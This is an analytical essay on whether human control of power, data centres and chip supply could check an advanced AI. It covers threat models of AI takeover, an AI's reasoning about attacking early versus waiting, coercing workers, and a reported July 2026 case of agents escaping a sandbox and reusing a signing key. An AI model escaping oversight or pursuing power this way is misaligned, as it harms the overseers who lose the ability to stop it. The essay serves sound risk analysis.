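# Whether physical human control of critical infrastructure would check an advanced AI system

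## What physical human control means and where the argument began

Physical human control is the power people have over artificial intelligence because the machines, power supplies and networks it depends on need people to run and repair them, or because people can shut them down. AI software runs on chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers that depend on grid electricity, cooling equipment and network cables. People built and maintain all of this. Some writers on AI risk conclude that an AI system acting against its makers could not get far, since technicians could cut its power or stop coming to work. Others think this check is weaker than it looks and weakens further as companies automate that work.

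The term covers three different powers, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

The most basic form of physical human control is AI's dependence on human labour. People have to mine copper, make chips, replace failed transformers and fix leaking coolant pipes. If they stopped, the AI would eventually stop too, even if nobody switched it off. This control lasts only until machines can do the same work, at which point AI would be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient.

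Disconnection is quicker and takes fewer people. An engineer can open a circuit breaker or pull a network cable, or a court can order a developer to suspend a model. All of these are kill switches in the broad sense of any technical or legal means of stopping an AI system quickly.

The people who run everything else have the power to refuse. A grid operator who receives an instruction to black out a city can leave the breakers closed. The AI keeps running, but neither it nor the person using it can black out the city through that operator.

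Any of these can exist without the others. There may be nobody with the authority to shut down a data centre, even if no robot could repair it. Engineers may keep the water supply running by hand while the AI system that caused the trouble goes on operating in another country.

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. Most of it now runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment. In a waterworks, a sensor reads the level in a tank, a small industrial computer compares the reading with a set value and starts a pump, and an operator in a control room watches the figures on a screen. A fault in OT can overflow the tank, whereas a fault in an office computer spoils a record or delays a bill. Software of any kind reaches valves and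 breakers through OT. Manual operation means running the equipment without the central computer system, for instance when a worker drives to the pumping station and starts the pump from a wall panel. People fall back on it when they no longer trust the software.

"Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI, whether they lost that ability suddenly or gradually. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) consider this too narrow. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, such as a dependable food supply, and reliably achieve them. On their definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can keep them from achieving their goals. This is a problem for a safeguard that works by turning things off. A government that shut down a hostile AI system, and with it the software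 that routes food to its cities, would regain control of the AI but could no longer reliably feed those cities.

### A sudden bid for power and a slow handover

The safeguard has to meet two different threats. One is a sudden bid for power by a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the standard reason to expect such a bid, which is that a system that plans ahead using a good model of the world has an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would be working against the people sent to contain it. Engineers design most emergency stops for accidents, so a breaker that reliably halts a runaway turbine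 has never had to work against something with a reason to keep the operator away from it.

The other threat is gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack. Companies and public agencies hand functions to AI one at a time because it does them more cheaply or better, until people still have formal authority but have lost the staff, skill or information to use it. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in which the economy, culture and the state can each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives acting on them, even if no AI seeks power.

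A kill switch is much better suited to the sudden bid than to the slow handover. If one identifiable system starts doing something alarming, people know what to turn off and when. In a slow handover, a port might hand over its crane scheduling one year, its customs checks the next and its maintenance planning the year after. It is hard to say when the harbour master should have shut something down, or which system, since the port may by then use dozens of unrelated systems, none of which has misbehaved.

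Slow remedies have the opposite weakness. A rule that every substation must keep trained staff, or a union contract that limits automation, can delay a handover for years, but it helps on the night of an attack only if it has already put the right people in the right place. Dependence on human labour is a strong check on an AI that acts early, while the world still runs on human work, but it is nearly useless against a handover, which replaces that work.

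The threats can also combine. A misaligned system capable of planning would have a reason to behave well while people automated the infrastructure around it, and to act only afterwards. Carlsmith's argument allows for this because he puts less weight than some earlier writers on a very rapid jump in AI capabilities. So even if a safeguard would defeat a bid for power this year, the system it guards against might have good reason to wait.

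### From Butler's clover to automated infrastructure

The argument from dependence is older than computers. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) built on "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published as Cellarius in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. The novel's narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machinery long ago, and he translates the treatise that caused the destruction. Its author considers the objection that machines can never be a form of life because they cannot reproduce without people to make them. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody says it has no reproductive system, and that people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

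Clover would die out if bees stopped visiting it, and the hope behind physical human control is that AI systems would depend on people in the same way. But bees keep visiting clover because they benefit from it, and Butler's treatise describes people in much the same position, because whoever fails to build and tend the best machines falls behind competitors who do.

The treatise also fairly states the reassuring view that people must remain the masters because a machine that stops serving them is doomed to extinction. It replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", because people would already suffer terribly if they stopped looking after the machines. The author reckons that the human race would be extinct in six weeks if stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge, so he proposes destroying only as much machinery as people can spare. He also thinks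 the human link is likely to go first in communication between machines. One engine's warning whistle works on another only through the driver's ears, but he expects that machines will one day hear it themselves.

None of this is evidence, and the six weeks is a figure from a satire. Still, Butler describes a slow handover, and he identified the main difficulty with the safeguard, which is that people and machines depend on each other.

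Alan Turing brought the off switch into the discussion in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, which Gonçalves (2023) quotes at length in *Irony with a Point*. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species feel greatly humbled. He granted the switch for the sake of argument, without proposing it as a safeguard or considering whether it would work. In his other broadcast that year, he supposed that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Gonçalves reads these statements as satire with a serious purpose, directed at intellectuals anxious about their own standing, and they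 offer little support for either side of the argument.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who named cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, considered whether such control would work in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the belief that people can step in at any time to change what their machines are doing. Programs that learned to play checkers could, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, clearly outplay the people who had written them. The programs were not more intelligent than their programmers in general, and Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He worried that people would react too slowly to stop a machine in time, just as a driver with good brakes still hits the wall if he reacts too late.

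Wiener then argued that people need to know when to stop a machine as well as have a way to stop it, because human action depends on feedback. This applies to every kill switch. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles work but send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand up. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Chin and colleagues divide a working control loop into sensing, deciding and intervening. In those terms, being able to open a breaker by hand gives people only the means to intervene.

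This kind of slowness can do harm even when a disaster develops gradually. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. Its owner could stop production on any day, but he goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the most confident modern statement of the safeguard in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he argues that an AI that somehow did want power would be powerless without human cooperation. In an essay adapted from the book, he includes robots that enslave us in a growing list of doomsday fears, along with swarms of nanobots.

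Pinker's claim is hard to fault as a description of a world in which people do the physical work. But people can cooperate with an AI without knowing it. A technician who swaps a failed drive in a server rack does not usually know what the server is running. An AI could therefore get all the human help it needed without anyone agreeing to help it take power. Its need for human cooperation would give much protection only if people knew what they were assisting and were willing to stop.

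Pinker's argument also depends on the work continuing to need people, which Carlsmith disputes. He points out that an AI system can control automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that runs on human labour. To use a railway that needs drivers and signallers, an AI must persuade, pay, trick or frighten them. If software runs the trains and signals, the AI needs to control only the software. Pinker and Carlsmith could both be right if Pinker's claim holds where infrastructure depends on workers and Carlsmith's holds where it doesn't. Their disagreement would then be largely a factual one about how much of the physical world already runs without people and how fast that share is growing.

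### The conditions

Carlsmith's case for catastrophe depends on six premises, so refuting any one of them is enough to rebut it. Physical human control bears most directly on the fifth, that power-seeking by AI systems will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. He put the chance of all six being true by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised that to more than 10 per cent.

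The safeguard also depends on several conditions all holding, so it has the same weakness. Seven independent conditions, each 90 per cent likely to hold, would all hold slightly less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The real conditions are not independent, and minor incidents do not require all of them. Suspending one chatbot for an afternoon, for example, does not require anyone to work a pumping station by hand. But people would need all the conditions to hold against a capable system integrated into the economy.

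1. AI systems need people. If machines could do the mining, building and repair, a withdrawal of human labour would threaten nothing.
2. People can cut an AI system off. They know where it is running, they can get at the equipment or order someone who can, and no copy carries on elsewhere.
3. They would accept the cost, including the loss of whatever useful work the system was doing, and somebody has the authority to decide.
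4. They can run critical infrastructure by hand for as long as its computer controls are down or under suspicion.
5. They notice in time. This is Wiener's condition, and it covers the six-month failure as well as the one-second one.
6. Enough of them refuse to cooperate, even when the AI system, or a person who commands it, offers money, makes threats or hides what the work is for.
7. All of this lasts while automation removes workers from the places where they could refuse, and surveillance makes refusal easier to detect and punish.

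## How many people AI systems need, and how soon robots could replace them

Nobody in this debate doubts that AI systems need people today. The disagreement is over how many, and for how much longer.

### The people behind a running model

In a data centre, technicians swap failed drives and power supplies, replace cables, repair coolant leaks and test the backup generators. Monitoring software can often identify the broken part, but a person still has to replace it.

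Supplying the electricity takes a much larger workforce. Operators run the power plants, other workers deliver the fuel, and line crews cut back trees and replace damaged transformers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that a grid has countless parts that can break and that people also have to make the replacements. A new transformer, for example, comes from a factory that needs steel and copper from other suppliers.

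Chip factories, or fabs, are probably the hardest part of AI's supply chain to staff with newcomers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee describes thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. He thinks much of the routine work in a fab is probably automated already, and that the people are there because machines break at night and somebody has to know how to fix them. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the whole supply chain for advanced chips. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step, and their engineers learn by apprenticeship. Other organisations have found their expertise difficult to copy.

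The mines further back in the supply chain, and the transport between all these places, need more people because the work is so spread out. If a fab needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, Lee says, somebody has to be at that mine. Somebody else has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, or squeeze through a crawl space to connect it. A machine that does 99 per cent of such a job still needs a person nearby to do the rest.

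The Globaia atlas of AI's physical supply chain maps 109 stages across 15 countries, from raw materials to AI services, and marks 32 of the stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current population of AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants somebody to do the research that would replace this guess. Most of those people wouldn't think of themselves as working for AI. A copper miner, for example, supplies data centres, hospitals and makers of household appliances, and can't easily refuse to supply one without refusing the others.

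### What self-sufficient AI means

In early 2026, Cotra defined an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. She counts the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry as part of the population. The definition appeared in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits.

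To keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. To grow, they would also have to run more copies of themselves. They could start by shrinking their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but they could shrink it only so far. After that, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power stations.

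The definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots while the station still had no robots. If everyone died then, the AI would be in trouble, although Cotra says it might find a creative solution. But she thinks AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

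She also expects a confusing period first, with many robots at work, AI doing most of the research, and a few people still doing odd jobs. It may not be clear then whether those people are still needed. This weakens the case for physical human control, because its supporters would be relying on workers whose importance nobody had measured.

### Would an AI that killed everyone destroy itself?

AI Impacts gives the clearest version of the argument that AI systems depend on people. It responds to a scenario by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that, in anything like today's world, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, because power stations would stop and nobody would replace the chips, which it says last about five to seven years.

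It then considers four objections. An AI might work out how to do all the necessary jobs, but it could not be sure of its skills until it had tried them, and it would be risking its whole future on them. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands but can't make a chip. The AI might practise first, but people could notice an AI running a fab or an electric grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. It might coerce or persuade people who have the skills, but it would need all the relevant people, all over the world. Finally, the AI might not care about surviving. AI Impacts grants this, but says that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. It adds that this remains possible, since some people commit murder-suicide.

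The answer about practising looks weakest. An AI would not need to practise in secret if companies were paying to train it, and a fab that handed its maintenance to AI would look successful. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on exactly these tasks because chip production is such a bottleneck.

Killing everyone can be a reasonable gamble for an AI that is still far from self-sufficient, even if it must rely on untested skills. It only has to be confident of learning to make chips before the existing ones wear out. Waiting is also dangerous, since people might shut it down or build a rival AI with different goals. If it gives itself a 60 per cent chance of rebuilding after an early attack, but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving undetected until it no longer needs anyone, it would do better to attack early, even if success were certain after the wait. Better oversight would lower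 its odds of surviving the wait and so make an early attack more attractive, but it would also give people a chance to defeat the attack while they still can.

The odds of the gamble depend heavily on how long the electricity supply would last without people. Sceptics of the AI Impacts argument say that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run unattended for weeks or months, and that solar panels and radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of radioactive decay, need no attention. Defenders expect the grid to fail within days, or two weeks at most. Nobody has tested this by leaving a national grid unattended, so both estimates come from reasoning about how its parts behave.

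Hydroelectric dams best support the sceptics' case because they need no fuel deliveries. Nuclear reactors support it less well. They hold enough fuel for a year or more, but they shut down automatically when the grid becomes unstable and need operators to restart them. Radioisotope generators hardly matter because the ones on spacecraft produce about a hundred watts, less than one large AI chip uses. A grid must also match supply to demand from second to second, and an unattended one might well collapse in days. An AI that controlled the switching could cut off cities that no longer needed power and keep one dam and one data centre running for much longer. Some data centres may have a dedicated power station, and an AI running in one of those would depend little on the rest of the grid.

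Another reply is that an AI could manage without the grid. In this scenario, a single chip runs an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and later from data centres. Each new chip and panel runs another copy of the AI, and the robots build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. That would give the AIs plenty of time to learn to make chips, and they could use a slow, wasteful method that is simpler than the industry's current one.

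The power needed for this is modest at first. Panels average roughly a fifth of their rated output, so a chip that drew one kilowatt continuously would need about five kilowatts of panels, or about one house roof, plus batteries for the night. Running 100,000 chips would take 500 megawatts of panels, a large solar farm. The plan could therefore keep a small group of AIs running while most existing AIs lost power.

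Some defenders of the dependence argument concede that an AI in this position could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. But the scenario assumes an AI of human ability that fits on about one chip, and robots that can wire up a solar panel and repair each other. It also assumes there are no people left. While people are alive, they would notice robots dismantling their solar panels.

The AI Impacts argument therefore holds up fairly well for today, when no robots could do that work, but it is much less reassuring about the future than Cotra's figure of tens of millions might suggest. That is how many people it takes to keep the present AI population running. An AI willing to start again with a hundred chips would need far less labor, so it could be ready to do without people long before robots had replaced them all.

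Writers also disagree about what an AI's dependence on people would prevent. The Sociable, summarising a report by the think tank RAND, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take as long as it liked to become independent, because people who had lost control would probably not get it back. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could take over and stay in charge while still needing people for important physical tasks. The need for maintainers gives an AI a reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't by itself give those people any say in what the AI does.

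### A data centre whose staff stop coming

A worked example shows how quickly each kind of dependence takes effect. The figures are round assumptions, except for the chip lifetime of five to seven years, which comes from AI Impacts.

A hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts and contains 100,000 AI chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. In this example, nobody comes to work one morning, and the data centre's tanks hold enough diesel to run the whole site for two days.

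If the grid has also failed, diesel runs out first. A litre gives roughly four kilowatt-hours of electricity in a large generator, so the site burns about 600,000 litres a day. Supplying that takes 20 deliveries a day by 30,000-litre tankers, or one every 72 minutes, and each tanker needs a driver. Storing a month's supply would take 18 million litres.

An AI in charge of the site could make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the site. Two days of diesel would last 20 days at a tenth of the load and 200 days at a hundredth. The lower load would still keep 1,000 chips running, provided the cooling could be cut by the same proportion. The generators would need fresh oil and filters well before the 200 days were up.

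The site lasts much longer if grid workers carry on as usual and keep the power on. If chips last six years on average and a steady share of those still working fails each day, the site loses about 46 chips a day at first. After a year 85 per cent still work, and half have failed after a little over four years.

That overstates what the site could do without repairs. Suppose the chips sit in servers of eight, and the AI needs all eight working together. The chance that a server gets through the first year without losing a chip is e^(−8/6), or about 26 per cent. After just over six months, half the servers would have lost at least one chip. A technician could build working servers from the good chips in broken ones, but without a technician those chips would go unused.

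| Situation | What runs out first | When |
|---|---|---|
| No grid, full load | Diesel | 2 days |
| No grid, one-tenth load | Diesel | 20 days |
| No grid, one-hundredth load | Diesel, if the generators last | 200 days |
| Grid working, no repairs | Servers with all eight chips working | Half gone in about 6 months |
| Grid working, chips moved between servers | Chips | Half gone in about 4 years |

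The table's biggest omission is cooling. A hall has far fewer pumps than chips, but a single failed pump might idle thousands of chips. A real site would therefore probably stop hall by hall, and sooner than the table suggests. At full load, however, fuel would still run out long before most chips failed. Even with ten times as much diesel and chips that failed three times as fast, the site would run out of fuel in 20 days, while half the chips would last more than 16 months.

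How quickly a refusal to work would affect an AI system depends on who refuses. During a power cut, a fuel driver's refusal could stop the site within days, while a refusal by the technicians would take months to stop it. Chip engineers are the hardest people to replace, but a strike at a chip factory would barely affect existing AI systems for years.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her newsletter she says it might come within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about how soon robots could do the physical work.

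Lee says a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is much easier for robots. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals a hand uses, so they can't train robots on those signals. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were.

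The evidence on this point somewhat favours Cotra. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery that way. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. A machine with mediocre hands can evidently do skilled work if something competent controls it. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though people might first have to fit existing machines with bigger knobs.

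Repair is a stronger argument for him. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days. Nobody will want a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, however well it works. Suppose a robot saves its owner $30 an hour around the clock, or $5,040 a week. If it needed a $6,000 repair every week, the owner would lose money even if the robot were free.

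The same problem would limit robots in a world without people. A group of robots can maintain itself only if each robot can repair or replace more than one other before it breaks down. If each robot runs for a week between failures and each repair takes 40 hours of robot work, including making the parts, the robots spend about a quarter of their time on repairs. If a repair takes 200 hours, they can't keep up, and the group shrinks.

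AI systems may also need people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on what those employees know, because doing so is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits are so obvious, since replacing a fab's workers would save their wages but might not make the fab run much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than the fabs can make, so the profit would come from building more fabs.

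This probably works better for the fabs than for the rest of the chain. Collier points out that for many of the thousands of upstream components, nobody would gain as much from automating production. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, from the same broad training, and she thinks physical skills could also arrive together.

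Lee's last argument is that deploying robots at scale takes a long time. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small Starship delivery robots were carrying lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases ten years ago, but the remaining cases proved very hard to predict. Once somebody has a robot that can do what a person can, Lee expects that making 100 million or a billion of them will take another 10 to 20 years.

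Cotra also describes a route that would need fewer robots. A very intelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can justify giving this a very low probability. Lee thinks it could take decades to develop. Little of this can be tested, and estimates depend mostly on how much one expects intelligence to achieve without long periods of experiment.

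### The robots of 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, up nearly 300 per cent on a year earlier, while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

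China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. PrimeBOT's personal robots start at about $3,000, and the company says it doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks. These robots are consumer products for homes, shops and classrooms, so their production numbers are weak evidence about who will maintain a power station.

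Most humanoids do not yet do the work that keeps AI running. IT之家 reports that theme parks, shops, reception desks and similar services accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot, the largest supplier, expects to have about 1,000 robots at one theme park operator by the end of the year. Unitree, the second largest, sells mainly to researchers, teachers and entertainers. Counterpoint's analyst says manufacturing and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Some humanoids already do industrial work, including AgiBot robots that load machines and help with assembly. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for a factory model to 5,000.

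The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, used a stricter count and found that companies sold around 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of those did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or firms collecting training data. Carmakers were trying out a handful or a few dozen in each plant. By comparison, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. These figures fit Lee's view that for most jobs a simpler machine bolted to the floor, with a person to feed it parts, is cheaper than a humanoid.

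Yet the totals alone would not rule out Cotra's date. Suppose companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year. They would have shipped about 100 million by the end of 2036, the lower of Lee's two figures. A Bank of America forecast quoted by the Straits Times, of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, implies nearly that growth rate. But the extrapolation is meaningful only if a robot that greets visitors at a theme park is an early version of one that can repair a substation. Cotra made this point in the debate when she said the debaters couldn't agree on whether a trend had started.

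### If the workers could build more workers

Once robots could do the work, growth might speed up sharply, which researchers call an industrial explosion. Today most output goes to consumption and to replacing worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no staff. With robot workers, the economy could put much more of its output into building factories and more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of this growth using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He estimated that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

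In their conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss a faster case, doubling every week, and the limits set by natural resources. Binder's yearly figure is more credible because he assumes no new technology.

Binder finds that robots and chips make up such a small share of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow growth. This bears on Lee's worry about repairs because a robot that wore out ten times as fast would cost roughly ten times as much per year. An automated economy could therefore run on fairly unreliable robots, though perhaps not on ones that had to go back to the factory every week.

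But he assumes an AI that can do all human work and robots it can use to do it, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. He says current systems are not close to this. Even if such an AI arrived today, he expects total output to take several years to double, because the world has few suitable robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. More people might work in factories during the boom.

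Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. He says the workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. People would remain necessary throughout that growth, but their physical control would be a weaker check, because keeping any given number of AI systems running would take only a twentieth as many people.

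### When a few thousand people are enough

Refusal by human workers would become useless once AI systems were fully self-sufficient, but it could become a very weak check well before then. Cotra therefore also asks when an AI population could get by with a few thousand people, who might need no special skills. They would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions, such as which valve to turn, while millions of robots did the rest of the work.

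Lee thinks AI could direct willing people in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, though he hopes people would not put up with it. Davidson and MacAskill also put human labour directed by AI in the first phase of an industrial explosion, before machines can reproduce without help. But Lee rejects the small number. He says the leftover jobs are too scattered and thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people.

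The arithmetic supports him for now. A low reading of Cotra's guess is that the AI population would need 20 million people. If robots did 95 per cent of their work, it would still need a million people, and at 99 per cent it would need 200,000. To reduce the number to 5,000, robots would have to do 99.975 per cent of the work, and most of the scattered jobs Lee describes would have to disappear. An AI willing to run far fewer copies could reach that number much sooner, as the solar panel scenario showed.

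The fewer skilled workers an AI needs, the more people have to refuse to help it for the refusal to work. If it needed 20 million of them across many countries, it could not guard them all, and getting their help would require something like a functioning economy, with wages, food, housing and governments that let people go to work. Five thousand workers would be easier to guard because they would fit in a small town. Cotra says that once the requirement falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

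An AI system that needed five thousand people could fill every post even if nearly everyone refused to help. Five thousand is about one in every 1.6 million people alive. If 99.99 per cent of humanity refused, the remaining 800,000 would be 160 times as many as it needed. How an AI might pay, persuade or frighten people into helping is a separate question.

Even 20 million people is only one person in 400, so the number of people an AI needs can't be the only protection today. Much of the protection comes from its need for people with particular skills in particular places. An AI could recruit a million enthusiasts and still be unable to run a chip fab if the few thousand engineers who understood it had left. Those engineers lose the power to stop the fab by leaving once AI can explain their job to an untrained person through an earpiece, even without robots. Training AI on expert knowledge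 could therefore weaken physical human control without putting anyone out of work.

### What to count

Cotra wants a detailed map of the industries behind AI, showing what people and machines do at each step and how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She would start with the physical automation of chip factories and power production. Globaia's atlas already traces many of the dependencies, and adding a headcount to each of its 109 stages would be a good start.

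Cotra and Lee would both watch the production of humanoid robots. Cotra would also track improvements in robotic hands, and Lee would track the cost of the robots and how easily people can repair them. They disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects specialised machines to leave people with the last 1 per cent of the work, so he would treat a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as the warning sign, even if they are not especially good.

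Robot shipments are the easiest measure to count but probably the least informative. Better measures would be how many robots do paid maintenance work in power stations, data centres and fabs, how long they run between failures, and how many hours of human work each repair takes. If those hours fell close to zero, Lee's best argument would no longer hold.

Headcounts should also record how long a newcomer takes to learn each job, with and without an AI giving instructions. A site with 50 staff who each need five years' training gives people more control than one with 500 staff whose replacements could be trained in a week. Researchers should also track how many chips it takes to run an AI of human ability, because that number determines how little surviving hardware an AI would need to start again.

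Data centre operators could measure one of these quantities now by keeping staff out of one hall for a month, with someone at the door in case of fire. They would record what broke and how much of the hall was still running at the end.

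## Who can switch off an AI system, and how

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer loads and runs it. People can stop one running copy, every copy in a building, or every copy that a developer hosts. Stopping copies on strangers' machines in other countries is much harder. Anyone who still has the weights after a shutdown can start the model again.

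### Stopping a program

The people who administer a computer can end any program on it with a single command, including an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. But an agent can create accounts or start other programs before anyone stops it, so a useful switch also has to cancel its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch that ends the agent and cancels its credentials. An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. The claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it comes from the company selling the switch.

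An agent can defeat this kind of switch if it gains an administrator's powers. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, after its agents took over an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 5 July staff took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and two days later they resumed testing. By 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had found another way out through the same kind of server. On 19 July agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in stored files, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the key was still in the files.

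OpenAI has since told its staff to pause any activity that its monitoring flags unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible default, but it helps only if the monitoring flags the right activity. Axios reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

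### Cutting a building's power or network

A data centre's operator can switch off the whole building. The electricity company can in principle do the same by cutting the grid supply, but batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. To stop the chips immediately, somebody on site has to open the breakers between the backup supply and the servers.

Disconnecting the network is less drastic than shutting the AI down, because the AI keeps running but can't send instructions to anything outside. Software can't plug a cable back in, but it may find another route. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got out through the package server, which could fetch things from outside for them. Anyone who wants to isolate a building has to find every such intermediary, as well as the spare cables and wireless links.

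Copies running at other sites are a bigger problem. Developers spread a service over several sites so that a fire at one doesn't interrupt their customers, and this would also keep an AI running if one site's power were cut. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many, rather than two or three. If so, the people able to switch off a single building could stop an incident confined to it but would make little difference to a larger one.

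### The June suspension of Fable and Mythos

A developer can suspend a model on every computer the developer controls, and can ask the cloud companies that offer the model to do the same. The US government tested this method more or less by accident in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

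Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would disable both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By the following day it had shut off access to both models, while its other models stayed available.

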